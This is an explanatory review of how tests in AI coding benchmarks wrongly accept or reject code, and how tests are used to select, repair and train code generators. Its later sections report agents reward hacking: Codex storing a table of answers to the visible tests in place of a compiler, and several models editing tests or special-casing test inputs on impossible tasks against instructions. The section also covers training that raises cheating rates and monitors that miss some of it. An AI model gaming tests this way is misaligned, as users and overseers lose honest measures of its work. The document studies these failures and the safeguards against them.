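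Harder tasks did not have better tests. The new tests also overturned at least one accepted patch in 97 of 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best agent scored only 45.89%. The average score fell by 16.46 points.

### Whether the added tests were fair

The 19.78% figure is reliable only if the tests behind it are. Both stages include a step for loosening tests, but when Yu, Cao and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks by hand, they found 53 in which the new tests still required details specific to the developers' patch. They corrected those tests before calculating the main results. Excluding the new tests for those 53 tasks gives a more cautious count of 1,683 rejected patches, or about 15%.

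The researchers also compared the models' votes with human judgements on 100 of the deliberately altered patches, and the two agreed on 98. In another sample of 100 rejected patches from the agents, two of the researchers attributed 47 rejections to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes. The other 18 fell into smaller categories, such as values of the wrong type. These checks are reassuring, but the people who ran them also built the method.

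Some of the rejections remain debatable. One task asked for a change in how Django, a framework for building websites, passes a database password to another program. The developers' patch converts the password to text first. Twenty-five patches did not, so they fail when the password is a number. The original tests tried only text passwords, but the strengthened tests also tried a number and rejected these patches. Whether the patches are wrong depends on whether Django's users may set the password as a number, which the paper's short summary of the task does not specify.

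### Other counts for the same benchmark

Two earlier studies measured false acceptance on SWE-bench and found lower figures. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write additional tests for SWE-bench Verified and for SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 tasks. Across the two sets, it found 36 tasks with inadequate tests and 345 wrong patches that the benchmark had accepted. One task required a plotting library to handle missing data. The original test had values missing from both x and y, so it missed a patch that crashed when only x had missing values.

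Some of the 345 patches had instead passed because of errors in the program that reads the benchmark's log to determine which tests passed. The program misread entries that ran over two lines, and in one case it recorded the comment "Regression for #9362" as the name of a test. Fixing the program revealed 64 wrongly accepted patches in SWE-bench Lite and 79 in SWE-bench Verified, some of which the added tests also caught. Before trusting a pass, a judge should therefore check that the software counts every result correctly, for example by making a test fail on purpose.

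To keep their added tests fair, Yu, Zhu and colleagues compared each agent's patch with the developers' patch on the same tests. When the results differed, two of the researchers reviewed them and had to agree on whether the original tests were inadequate. But careful review can't make up for tests that miss most mistakes. When *SWE-ABS* applied UTBoost's tests to its own 11,041 patches, the tests rejected only 105, or about 1%. A low count of wrong patches may therefore mean only that the added tests were weak.

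For each task, SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed along with their fix. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran all the projects' other tests on 877 accepted patches from three agents. About 7.8% of the patches failed, which means they had broken something that used to work. The researchers ignored tests of coding style, and ran each remaining test that had exposed a failure 20 times on the developers' patch to exclude tests with unstable results.

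They also built a tool, PatchDiff, in which a model writes tests that pass on one patch and fail on another. To count, a test had to pass all 20 runs on one patch and fail at least once in 20 runs on the other. With it, they found that 29.6% of the accepted patches behaved differently from the developers' patches. A difference is not necessarily an error, so the researchers examined 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 to be wrong and four to be correct, but could not decide about the other 51 because the problem descriptions did not specify the behaviour in question.

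From this sample, Wang and colleagues estimated that about 11% of all accepted patches were wrong, which had inflated the agents' scores by just over six percentage points. That estimate counts none of the undecided patches as wrong; if all of them were, the share would be about 31%. The 20% from *SWE-ABS* lies between these figures, although it comes from different agents and stronger tests. More testing could reveal further differences between patches, but it could not show whether the 51 undecided patches were correct, because nobody had specified what the code should do.

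## How to tell when the test is wrong and not the code

A program can fail a test because the test is wrong, and a judge who trusts that test will reject correct code. These false rejections are harder to prove than false acceptances. A single wrong program that passes shows that a test suite is too weak. But Aggarwal and Hu (2026) point out in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* that a failing program proves nothing by itself, because either the program or the test may be wrong. Somebody has to compare the test with the specification to find out which, and most specifications are informal.

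### Why a correct candidate can fail

Sometimes the specification has two reasonable readings and the test accepts only one. BigCodeBench, a collection of short Python tasks, includes one that asks for a chart of monthly sales for several products, with shading to show the standard deviation (how much the sales vary). The task doesn't say whether to shade a separate band for each product or a single band around the overall average, but the tests accept only separate bands. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes one model's solution that drew a single band. A model judge endorsed it, but the tests rejected it.

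In other cases the specification is clear but leaves a choice open, and the test accepts only one option. One task in SWE-bench Verified concerns a Django date selector that crashed when given a very large year, month or day. The task is to stop the crash, but the bug report doesn't specify what the selector should return instead. The test accepts only the text `0-0-0`. As Aggarwal and Hu explain, a programmer could reasonably return the submitted values because the selector already does that for other invalid dates, but this fix would fail the test.

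A broken environment can make a correct candidate fail even when the test matches the specification. The research organisation Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks when it runs SWE-bench Verified, because they do not run reliably on its machines. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, typical causes are tests that need network access and project versions incompatible with the libraries the task specifies. Similarly, one test in the BigCodeBench chart task counts only axis marks stored as whole numbers. On Apple computers, recent versions of the plotting library store them as decimals, so every correct chart fails that test.

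A test can also require something impossible. Another BigCodeBench task gives the program three files whose names, once cleaned up, all become `txt`. The test expects `['txt', 'txt', 'txt']`, but no folder can hold three files with the same name. A correct program adds a suffix to keep the names distinct, so it fails the test.

### Audits of SWE-bench

Developers wrote SWE-bench's tests for their own fixes, so some tests reject other correct fixes. OpenAI tried to remove the unfair tasks when it created SWE-bench Verified in 2024. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500.

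Many unfair tests survived. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, reports an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks. At least six software engineers reviewed each one, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. OpenAI concluded that at least 59.4% of the 138 tasks had tests that reject correct solutions:

- In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests are too *narrow*, meaning that they require a particular implementation. One task asks a diagram tool to show Python's type declarations. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task never mentions, so a solution without a function of that name fails before any test can run.
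- In 18.8%, the tests are too *wide*, meaning that they check for things the task does not ask for. In one case the developers had fixed three problems with a mathematical function in a single change. The task describes one of the problems, but the tests cover all three.
- The other 5.1% have miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% covers only the tasks OpenAI audited, which its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Unfair tests are one reason a model fails, so they are probably more common among these tasks. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) warns against applying the figure to all 500 tasks. The audit found about 82 faulty tasks, so if the 362 unaudited tasks were all sound, the overall rate would be 16.4%. For it to reach 59.4%, 215 of those 362 would have to be faulty, even though o3 solved them consistently.

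Aggarwal and Hu show that unfair tests are much more common among unsolved tasks. They gave two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the specification and tests of every task in SWE-bench Verified, and flagged a task if both models thought that some reasonable fix would fail its tests. They flagged 23% of all tasks, 85% of those that none of the 30 leading agents had solved, and 5% of those that at least 90% of the agents had solved. The two models seem fairly reliable at this. On a separate set of tasks, they flagged 89% of those whose tests human audits had found too strict and only 4% of those known to be fair. However, these were clear cases, and nobody has measured how well the models do on borderline ones.

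An earlier review for Epoch AI, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), estimated a lower error rate for the benchmark, between 5% and 10%. Brand and Denain identified 85 tasks that none of five leading agents had solved, inspected 40 of them and judged 14 invalid. Extending that share to all 85 tasks gives an error rate of about 6% for the whole benchmark, and including tasks that only one or two agents had solved raises it to 10%.

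That is well below the 16.4% implied by OpenAI's audit, even though Brand and Denain deliberately applied a strict standard. They called one task invalid because its bug report mentions only negative hours, while the tests also check negative minutes. Aggarwal and Hu would accept such a test, since a good fix should also work on closely related inputs. OpenAI's count deserves more weight because more people reviewed more tasks, but OpenAI is not a neutral party, since its models' failures look less serious if the tests are at fault.

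Unfair tests also distort comparisons between models, because a model trained on the developers' fix may pass by reproducing the unstated detail, which is poor evidence of programming skill. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require an `edit_only` parameter that the task does not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it had memorized the parameter from a later version of Django.

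### A replacement with similar faults

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* describes how people checked its tests for relevance and unstable results. But OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken.

An automatic filter checked all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as suspicious. Models with access to the project's code then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set. In a parallel review, five engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. Both counts leave out any broken tasks that the filter missed.

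Some broken tasks accept incomplete solutions rather than reject correct ones, because their tests check too little. The engineers saw this as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. The other categories are overly strict tests, missing requirements and misleading instructions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task that asked for a single space where the hidden test expected two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail.

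The best score on the public tasks had reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, solving every sound task would give a model only 70%, so the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Weak tests probably account for some of these passes and lucky guesses for others. Models may also have copied some solutions. The Decoder reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark in June after finding that some models had copied the solution from a project's history.

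The firm replaced it with DeepSWE, a benchmark whose tasks were written from scratch and reviewed. Even so, *TestJack* (2026) classifies 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks (25.7%) as underspecified, meaning that the task omits a requirement and most otherwise successful models do not meet it.

### Does loosening a strict test let good code through?

Audits rely on people or models reading the tests, but Aggarwal and Hu also checked their flags by running code. On the SWE-bench Verified tasks they had flagged, they collected 2,186 patches that had failed the tests written for the fix but had broken nothing else. Claude Opus 5.5 then loosened each test by removing only requirements on points the specification left open, and 61% of the patches passed the new tests.

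Loosening any test lets more patches pass, including wrong ones. As a control, the researchers took 79 tasks that neither model had flagged and forced Claude to loosen those tests too. Of the patches that had failed the original tests, 29% then passed. Most of these came from five tasks. The researchers inspected a few patches from each, and in four of the five tasks the patches missed a related case that the original test had rightly covered. When Claude was free to leave the control tests alone, it changed none of them.

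The flagged tests therefore seem to reject a good deal of correct code, but 61% is an upper limit, because some of the patches that passed may still be wrong. If all the patches that passed were correct, each of the 30 leading agents would gain between 33 and 60 of the 500 tasks, with a median gain of 45 tasks, or nine percentage points. The stronger tests in *SWE-ABS* had lowered scores by about 15 points. The two corrections affect different patches and favour different agents, so they do not simply cancel out.

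### The re-examination of BigCodeBench

BigCodeBench looks well tested, with an average of 5.6 tests per task and a reported branch coverage of 99%. When Elasky and colleagues reviewed all 1,140 tasks, they flagged 646 (57%) as having at least one fault. Many tasks had several, and the total came to 1,231:

| Fault | Count |
|---|---|
| The specification has two or more reasonable readings | 552 |
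| The test crashes or requires an impossible result | 358 |
| The test passes trivial programs | 243 |
| The specification contradicts itself or misdescribes the input or output | 72 |
| The specification gives away how to write the program | 6 |

One of the ambiguous tasks asks for a series of random dates between a start date and an end date. The text says that the length should match the number of days in the range, and that both the start and the end are "inclusive". From 1 January to 10 January, that implies a length of 10. But the test subtracts one date from the other:

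```python
from datetime import date
(date(2026, 1, 10) - date(2026, 1, 1)).days   # 9
```

Two models had independent reasons to return 10 dates, and a judge endorsed both programs. The test rejected them because it required 9.

The 57% includes tests that are too weak as well as tests that reject correct code, so it is not a rate of false rejection. About a quarter of the faults are minor ones that might confuse a reader but would not change a verdict. Language models did most of the flagging. Gemini 2.5 Flash reviewed most of the tasks, and two other models reviewed those where its output was unusable. Elasky and colleagues compared the reviewers' judgements with a stronger model's on only five tasks. The two agreed on all five, but with so few cases the true rate of agreement could be as low as 57%.

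The review independently flagged nine of ten faulty tasks that users had already reported publicly, which is some better evidence that it found real faults. This shows that it misses few known faults, but not how often it flags a sound task. In Aggarwal and Hu's experiment, GPT-6.1 Sol on its own flagged 18% of the fair tasks, and requiring a second model to agree reduced this to 4%. Elasky and Nakasako's earlier pass over the same 1,140 tasks found 208 ambiguous specifications, compared with 552 in the later one, so the number evidently depends a great deal on what the reviewer considers ambiguous.

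### How a contest can magnify a faulty test

Elasky and colleagues argue that faulty tests do more harm when a proposer and a critic compete than when a judge examines a program alone. In the date task, suppose the proposer returns 10 dates and the critic correctly says that the program will fail the test. If the test result decides who wins, the critic is rewarded and the proposer loses for following the specification. The critic then has a reason to look for faulty tests instead of faulty code, provided it can see the tests or guess what they require.

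A faulty test can also skew the measurement in the other direction. If the proposer convinces the judge that 10 is right, the test counts the judge's correct verdict as a wrong endorsement. Elasky and colleagues say this mismatch between text and test was the largest source of critics' apparent wrong endorsements in their debates.

Elasky and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which two copies of GPT-5-mini each wrote a program and argued for it to a weaker model, GPT-5-nano, which acted as the judge. The judge endorsed 90% of the wrong programs after a debate, compared with 30% when it saw the programs without any arguments. The researchers attribute the increase to faults in the specifications and tests.

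That explanation is doubtful. When Elasky and Nakasako first described the experiment, they blamed a judge that was too easily persuaded. If both programs were wrong, the judge tended to treat one of the two confident debaters as right, and its verdicts were correct only 11% of the time, compared with 62% when the models argued for their programs without answering each other. By their account, the experiment also used a version of BigCodeBench that they had already cleaned up. It had two proposers, not a proposer and a critic, so it did not directly test the argument about critics.

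Repairing the benchmark raised the accuracy of the judge's verdicts by 20 to 25 percentage points, so faulty tests matter. To show that they hurt debate in particular, researchers would have to compare debate with a judge working alone, on the same tasks, before and after the repairs.

Contests between models are also a good way to find faulty tests. Elasky and Nakasako noticed that when two models examined each other's programs, their disagreements often exposed ambiguities in the task. The later review therefore gave reviewers a transcript of a debate on each task. A critic's complaint about a test is worth investigating, as long as the critic isn't rewarded merely because the test fails good code.

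### What to do with a contested test

The judge should first run the test on known-correct code in a clean environment. If that code also fails, the failure is not evidence about whether the candidate is correct. One BigCodeBench task requires programs to use a constant called `DATA`, but the test file never defines it, so every program stops with an error. The error message usually shows whether the test or the environment is at fault.

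A test may be too strict even if the reference solution passes it. For example, the developers' patches pass even the narrow tests in SWE-bench Verified. Running several correct programs that solve the problem in different ways is more informative than running the reference solution alone. The reference solution may also be wrong, as Liu and colleagues found for 18 tasks in HumanEval.

The next step is to look for a second reading of the specification. Aggarwal and Hu gave their model reviewers a method that a person can use as well:

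1. List everything the test requires, including names, values, order, types and the wording of messages.
2. Mark each requirement as stated in the specification, settled by convention or existing code, or open.
3. For each open requirement, describe a reasonable solution that would violate it.

A contrived solution does not count, nor does one that fixes only the exact example in the bug report. For the date selector, the list would include the value `0-0-0`. The bug report does not determine that value, and returning the submitted date is a reasonable alternative, so the test is too strict. The judge should also look at the surrounding code before deciding that a requirement is open. Aggarwal and Hu's reviewers could not see that code, so they may have flagged some fair tests.

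One of three remedies for a faulty test is to amend the task text. This is right when the user needs the detail that the test checks, for example because other programs call a function by a particular name. The proposer must then have a chance to revise the candidate. Elasky and colleagues amended the text of the date task to specify a length of 9. That is enough for a benchmark, where the text and test only have to agree. In a company's booking system, the user would probably want all 10 days, so the test should change instead.

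Amending the test is right when the detail does not matter. For the three files called `txt`, Elasky and colleagues replaced the impossible list with a set of properties. The program must return three different names, each containing `txt` and made up only of letters and digits. Any sensible way of making the names different now passes.

Dropping the task is the last resort, for cases where two readings lead to opposite verdicts and no small change to the text can settle which is right. Elasky and colleagues dropped only four of the 1,140 tasks for this reason.

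An amended test needs checking before anyone relies on it. Aggarwal and Hu accepted a loosened test only if it still failed on the unrepaired code and passed on the developers' patch and the other patches that had passed before. These checks do not show whether the test has become too loose. One of their amended tests, for the location of a Pylint folder, accepted any full path that included the tool's name, so a wrong answer such as `/tmp/pylint` would have passed. The judge should therefore also write a few plausible wrong programs, confirm that the amended test rejects them, and then run it on every candidate that was judged with the old test.

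## Using tests to select, repair and train code generators

Developers of AI coding systems also run tests before anyone judges the finished code. They can use the results to choose which of many candidates a system returns, guide a model's repairs, and decide which behaviour training reinforces. All three uses can improve the code, but they also make passing the tests weaker evidence that it is correct, because the system has chosen or changed the code to pass them.

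### Choosing among many candidates

If trusted tests exist, a system can return any candidate that passes them, although on a hard task most passing candidates may be wrong. Usually the user supplies only a description. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, therefore had the model that wrote the programs write the tests as well. Some of those tests are wrong, so the method looks for programs and tests that support each other:

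1. The model writes many programs and, in separate requests, many tests, each with an input and an expected output.
2. The system runs every program on every test.
3. It groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests.
4. It multiplies the number of programs in each group by the number of tests they pass, and returns a program from the group with the highest product.

Suppose a model writes four programs for `largest`. A and B are correct, C starts from `best = 0`, and D returns the number furthest from zero. The model also writes four tests, the last of which is wrong:

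| Test | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `[3, 1, 2]`, expecting 3 | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| `[2, -9]`, expecting 2 | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| `[-5, -2]`, expecting −2 | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| `[-5, -2]`, expecting −5 | fail | fail | fail | pass |

A and B form a group of two programs that pass three tests, so the group scores 2 × 3 = 6. C and D each form a group of one that passes two tests, so each group scores 1 × 2 = 2. The system returns A or B without any information about which tests are correct.

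The method assumes that wrong programs rarely agree with each other. If the model had written the faulty program C four times and a correct program once, the copies of C would score 4 × 2 = 8 and the correct program 1 × 3 = 3. Knight and Leveson found that separately written programs do share mistakes.

The method raised the share of HumanEval tasks that the model code-davinci-002 solved with a single returned program from 47.0% to 65.8%. On much harder contest problems, the share rose only from 0.7% to 2.1%. On 53 of the 164 HumanEval tasks, a weaker model generated a correct program, but the winning group did not contain it. Chen and colleagues attribute about four-fifths of these cases to the model misunderstanding the task. When four weaker models used tests written by code-davinci-002 instead of their own, their success rates on HumanEval rose by a further 1.8 to 11.0 percentage points.

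Researchers still compare new methods with CodeT, as in *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026), but it is no longer the best available. Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *ExPairT-LLM*, report a success rate 16.6% above CodeT's. Their method asks the model to choose between two answers instead of working out the expected one. Suppose the task is to return the length of a text, and the candidate programs return 6, 5 or 4 for "Banana". The model compares these answers in pairs, and 6 wins. A program that always returns 6 would also be in the winning group, so the method asks the model for an input on which two of the group's programs differ, such as "Apple", and runs both to confirm that they do. The method assumes that at least one candidate is correct, and it still returns a program when none is.

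### Repairing code from test output

In a repair loop, the system runs a candidate on the tests, gives the model the output of any failing tests, asks for a revision and runs the tests again. It stops when all the tests pass or the budget runs out. The output often shows what the model missed. In one case from Django, an agent had to make a function reject an argument of the wrong type. Its first patch skipped the check if the argument was an empty list, because Python treats an empty list as false. A test with an empty list failed, and the agent's second patch applied the check to empty lists too.

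A newly reported bug usually has no test yet, so an agent fixing it often writes its own. It can then make the same mistake in both the code and the tests. An agent that never thinks of lists without a positive number may write `largest` with `best = 0` and test it on `[3, 1, 2]` and `[7]`. Both tests pass, and the agent stops. Asking it for ten more tests may not help, because the same oversight shapes those tests too.

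Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *EXECCRITIC*, divided the work between two agents:

1. The test agent reads the bug report and the faulty project. It writes a test, the command that runs it and a short description of the behaviour it checks.
2. Control software runs the test on the faulty code and accepts it only if it fails there without a technical error, which makes it a fail-before test. The test agent has five attempts.
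3. The software freezes the accepted test, so neither agent can change it.
4. The repair agent writes a patch without seeing the test's code. If the patch fails, the agent receives the output and may revise the patch, up to five times.
5. As soon as a patch passes, the software submits it. The repair agent may also submit a failing patch if it thinks the test is wrong.

The benchmark's official tests then determine whether the patch resolves the task. If the test agent produces no acceptable test, the software submits the repair agent's first patch.

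The researchers first kept the repair agent fixed, using the fairly small open model Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B, and changed only the source of the tests. Without a test, the agent resolved 61.2% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. With tests written by another copy of the same model, it resolved 57.3%, or about 20 fewer tasks than without a test. With tests written by OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol, it resolved 65.3%, or about 20 more tasks than without a test. Each rate is an average over three repair runs, but each test agent wrote its tests only once, so some of the difference could be luck.

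The tests differed greatly in quality. A useful test should fail on the faulty code and pass on the developers' own repair. The small model wrote such a test for 22.2% of the tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol for 87.8%. The control software checks only that a test fails on the faulty code, because the developers' repair doesn't exist yet when a bug is new. It can therefore accept a test that rejects the right fix, which may lead the repair agent to abandon a correct patch.

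Even a sound test may cover too little. Repairing code with feedback from generated tests raised GPT-5.6 Sol's resolved rate from 81.5% to 85.7% on SWE-bench Verified, but only from 61.6% to 62.3% on SWE-Bench Pro. Feedback from SWE-Bench Pro's own fail-before tests raised the rate there to 73.4%. Tao and colleagues suggest that one generated test, aimed at one behaviour, misses more on SWE-Bench Pro. The median task in that benchmark has three official fail-before tests, compared with one in SWE-bench Verified.

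### Rewarding a model for test results

In *reinforcement learning*, a model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores each one, and training makes the model more likely to behave as it did in the high-scoring attempts. Tests can provide the score without anyone having to read the code. But if incorrect code passes the tests, training reinforces the mistake.

A good reward is harder to design for a model that writes tests. If the model earns a point whenever a program fails, its best test is `assert False`, which no program can pass, and if it earns a point whenever a program passes, its best test is `assert True`. Requiring the test to fail on the faulty code before the fix does not exclude `assert False`. A less obvious impossible test might require an error message that is not in the specification.

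Tao and colleagues avoid both extremes by running each test on code that they already know to be right or wrong. They use the faulty code, the developers' repair and up to eight other patches that the official tests have accepted or rejected. For these eight, they calculate the test's *balanced accuracy*:

½ × (share of right patches that pass + share of wrong patches that fail)

If there are four right patches and four wrong ones, both `assert False` and `assert True` score 0.5. A test that accepts all the right patches but also one wrong patch scores ½ × (1 + 0.75) = 0.875. The reward depends on this score and on two conditions that the test must meet first:

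| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| The agent submits no valid test | −0.2 |
| The test passes on the faulty code or fails on the developers' repair | 0 |
| It meets both conditions, with balanced accuracy below 0.8 | 0.2 |
| It meets both conditions, with balanced accuracy from 0.8 to just below 1 | 0.5 |
| It meets both conditions and judges every patch correctly | 1 |

Neither `assert False` nor `assert True` gets any credit, because the first fails on the developers' repair and the second passes on the faulty code. The scheme's weaknesses are that it needs bugs somebody has already repaired and that it inherits any mistakes in the official tests used to label the other patches.

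Without a known repair, researchers need other evidence that a test is sound. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) adapts CodeT's idea and discards tests that do not fit the generated programs. In *DebateCoder*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2025) have different models write tests for each other's code and revise the code based on the results.

During training, the repair agent gets feedback from only one of the official tests, but most of its reward depends on passing the rest. A patch that passes the full suite earns 1.5 on the first attempt or 1.0 after revisions. A patch that passes only the feedback test earns 0.2, one that fails it earns 0.1, and one that alters the tests earns nothing.

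Training nearly tripled the test agent's rate of useful tests. It rose from 22.2% to 39.6% after the model had imitated 5,000 examples from a stronger model, and to 62.2% after reinforcement learning. The next table shows the resolved rates on SWE-bench Verified for every combination of test source and repair agent:

| Source of the feedback | Untrained repair agent | Trained repair agent |
|---|---|---|
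| No test | 61.2% | 68.3% |
| Untrained test agent | 57.3% | 64.6% |
| Trained test agent | 64.1% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.3% | 73.5% |
| The benchmark's own fail-before tests | 69.4% | 77.6% |

The trained pair reached 72.6%, 11.4 points above the starting rate. Of that gain, 7.1 points came from the trained repair agent's better first patches and 4.3 from the trained test agent's feedback. Weak tests also harmed the trained repair agent, which did 3.7 points worse with them than with no test.

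The trained pair also used more computation than the repair agent alone, since it had to write tests and revise patches. Tao and colleagues say that the comparison does not correct for this. Revision took fairly little computation, with the repair agent averaging 13 extra turns, or steps, in the 120 runs that needed it. But nobody has shown how much the repair agent would have gained by using the same computation to write, for example, several independent patches.

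### Full marks on the visible tests

A model that learns or searches for a higher test score may raise the score, here the share of tests passed, without doing what its user asked. This is called *reward hacking*. Zhao and colleagues built the SpecBench benchmark to measure it in large programs. The 30 tasks range from a parser for the JSON data format, with a reference implementation of about 1,500 lines, to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines.

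For each task, the agent receives a specification and an average of 59 visible tests, each of which checks a single feature. An average of 93 held-out tests then combine the same features. In a database task, for example, the visible tests check separately whether the program can join tables, group rows and filter the groups. A held-out test may need all three in one query, which the specification requires the program to support. The researchers define

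gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

All the agents passed nearly every visible test, but their held-out scores varied widely. Claude Code's gap ranged from 43 to 48 points, depending on the search method.

The gap also grew with the size of the reference implementation, by 27 points for every tenfold increase in lines of code (28 in the paper's summary). This figure is for the 90th percentile, the level that nine out of ten runs stay below, so the typical gap may grow more slowly. The fit is also loose, with an R² of 0.21, so program size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation.

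Part of the growth may come from the visible tests, which cover large programs much more thinly. The shortest tasks have an average of 53 visible tests for 5,100 lines of reference code, or one per 96 lines. The longest have 54 for 45,600 lines, or one per 844. The experiment does not show what would happen if the number of visible tests grew with the program.

Zhao and colleagues call the difference a "reward hacking gap" and state that a positive value reflects gaming. A positive value is not enough to infer gaming, because an agent that honestly tries to build a database and fails will also have a gap. *Countdown-Code* (2026), another study of reward hacking, warns against this inference and uses a separate model to distinguish cheating from ordinary failure.

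Most of SpecBench's own evidence suggests inability rather than cheating. When the researchers read a selection of the programs, they found few deliberate exploits. Far more often, an agent had built features that worked alone but not together. One database program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones, because its code for grouping rows could not find columns that came from a joined table. Weaker models also had larger gaps between their visible and held-out scores, as one would expect if the tasks were too hard for them.

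The researchers then added tests of combined features to the visible set. This should have closed the gap if agents had only neglected what the visible tests left out. In the database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, and the remaining 9 points represent just one of the task's 11 held-out tests. But the gap grew by 25 points for a C compiler and hardly changed on several other tasks.

A compiler that had never been fitted to SpecBench's tests also passed fewer of the held-out tests (83.3%) than the visible ones (97.8%). Claude Opus 4.6 had written it under human supervision, using a different suite of more than 900 C programs. That suite contained only valid programs, and nearly all the compiler's failures on SpecBench came from invalid programs that it should have rejected, such as one that passes three values to a function with two parameters. The 14.5-point gap came from this omission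 in the earlier tests, not from gaming SpecBench.

In one clear case of gaming, on the C compiler task, OpenAI's agent Codex produced a 2,900-line table of stored answers to the visible tests instead of a compiler. The table scored 97% on the visible tests and 0% on the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that scored 53% and 43%, respectively. The search method selected the table because it compared candidates only by their scores on the visible tests.

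That search method was AIDE, one of three that the paper compares. All four researchers work for the company Weco AI, and three of them helped create AIDE, so they had an interest in the comparison. The results do not particularly favor AIDE. Codex got its best held-out score with AIDE, but another agent, OpenCode, had its largest gap with it, and the paper's most striking failure also came from an AIDE run.

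The cause of the gap matters little to a user who has only the visible score, since the program is worse than it looks either way. It matters a great deal to a developer, because more capable models should make fewer ordinary mistakes but may also be better at getting around a test.

### How often models exploit tests

To measure exploitation directly, researchers need tasks that models cannot pass honestly. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) created such tasks by changing the tests in SWE-bench and in LiveCodeBench, a collection of shorter programming problems. One version changed a single expected answer, for example from 4 to 5. The other kept the original test and added a copy with a different answer, so that the two contradicted each other. The researchers told the models to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong,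 so any pass counted as cheating.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed answer and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On LiveCodeBench tasks with one changed answer, it passed only 2.9%. To pass, the models edited the tests, wrote code that recognised the test cases, or interfered with the comparison of results. On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider mix of methods.

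A model might follow a test whose expected answer was changed in good faith, because in real projects the test is sometimes a better guide than a vague bug report, but this explanation doesn't apply when tests contradict each other. These rates come from 2025 models in a situation designed to encourage cheating, and they do not show how often a model cheats when it could pass the tests honestly.

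Training can make cheating more common. According to Zhao and colleagues, the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which tests tool-using agents, found that reinforcement learning raised the exploit rate from 0.6% to 13.9%. They also report that *Countdown-Code* found that a model that had seen cheating in just 1% of its training examples later cheated on a large scale during reinforcement learning.

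Zhong and colleagues tried several countermeasures, including strict instructions that told the model to stop if it found a faulty test and not to shape its code around the tests. On LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, switching to these instructions cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%, but o3 still cheated on 33% of the tasks. On SWE-bench, GPT-5's rate fell only from 66% to 54%.

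Letting models end a task by asking for human help was more effective on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks. It cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1's rate fell much less from its initial 50%. Allowing several submissions raised the models' average success on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, but also raised cheating on the contradictory ones from 33% to 38%.

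Another model can check the record of an agent's work for cheating. Such monitors caught 86–89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench but only 42–65% on SWE-bench, where the agents changed larger programs.

### Safeguards and the evidence for them

Having a separate agent write the tests is a sensible way to keep one oversight from affecting both the code and its tests, but there is little direct evidence that it helps. The main comparisons by Tao and colleagues change who writes the tests, but none has one agent write both the patch and the frozen test. The weak tests that lowered the resolved rate also came from a separate agent. Test quality clearly matters, and two copies of one model can still misread a bug report in the same way, so the tests should come from a stronger or at least a different model where possible.

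Stopping the coder from editing the tests is better supported by evidence. Zhong and colleagues let agents read the tests but not edit them, and restored the original tests before scoring. The agents performed about as well as before on the original tasks, and cheating fell most for models such as Claude Opus 4.1 that had mainly cheated by editing the tests. The restriction did not stop agents from writing code that recognised the test cases.

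A frozen test can also be wrong, and then it blocks a correct repair. *TDD-Agent* (2026) instead lets one agent revise both the code and the tests after a failure. The agent can then correct a bad test that rejects correct code, but it can also weaken a good test to make a failure disappear. It is safer to let the coder dispute a test and have someone else decide whether to change it. The option to ask for human help worked this way, as did the repair agent's freedom to submit a patch that still failed.

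Held-out tests are the strongest of these safeguards. Hiding the tests cut successful cheating in *ImpossibleBench* almost to zero, partly by design, since an agent can hardly pass an impossible test that it has never seen. The agents also did worse on the original tasks without the tests to guide them. SpecBench avoids most of this drop in performance by using visible tests for feedback and held-out tests for the final evaluation.

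Held-out tests can judge the final code fairly only if the search doesn't use their results. If AIDE had compared candidates by held-out scores, it would have kept the real compiler (43%) over the table of answers (0%). But judging the final code would then have required new tests, as it does when a programmer has fixed code to pass particular tests. Held-out tests should also include kinds of input that the visible tests leave out, as the compiler that accepted invalid programs showed.

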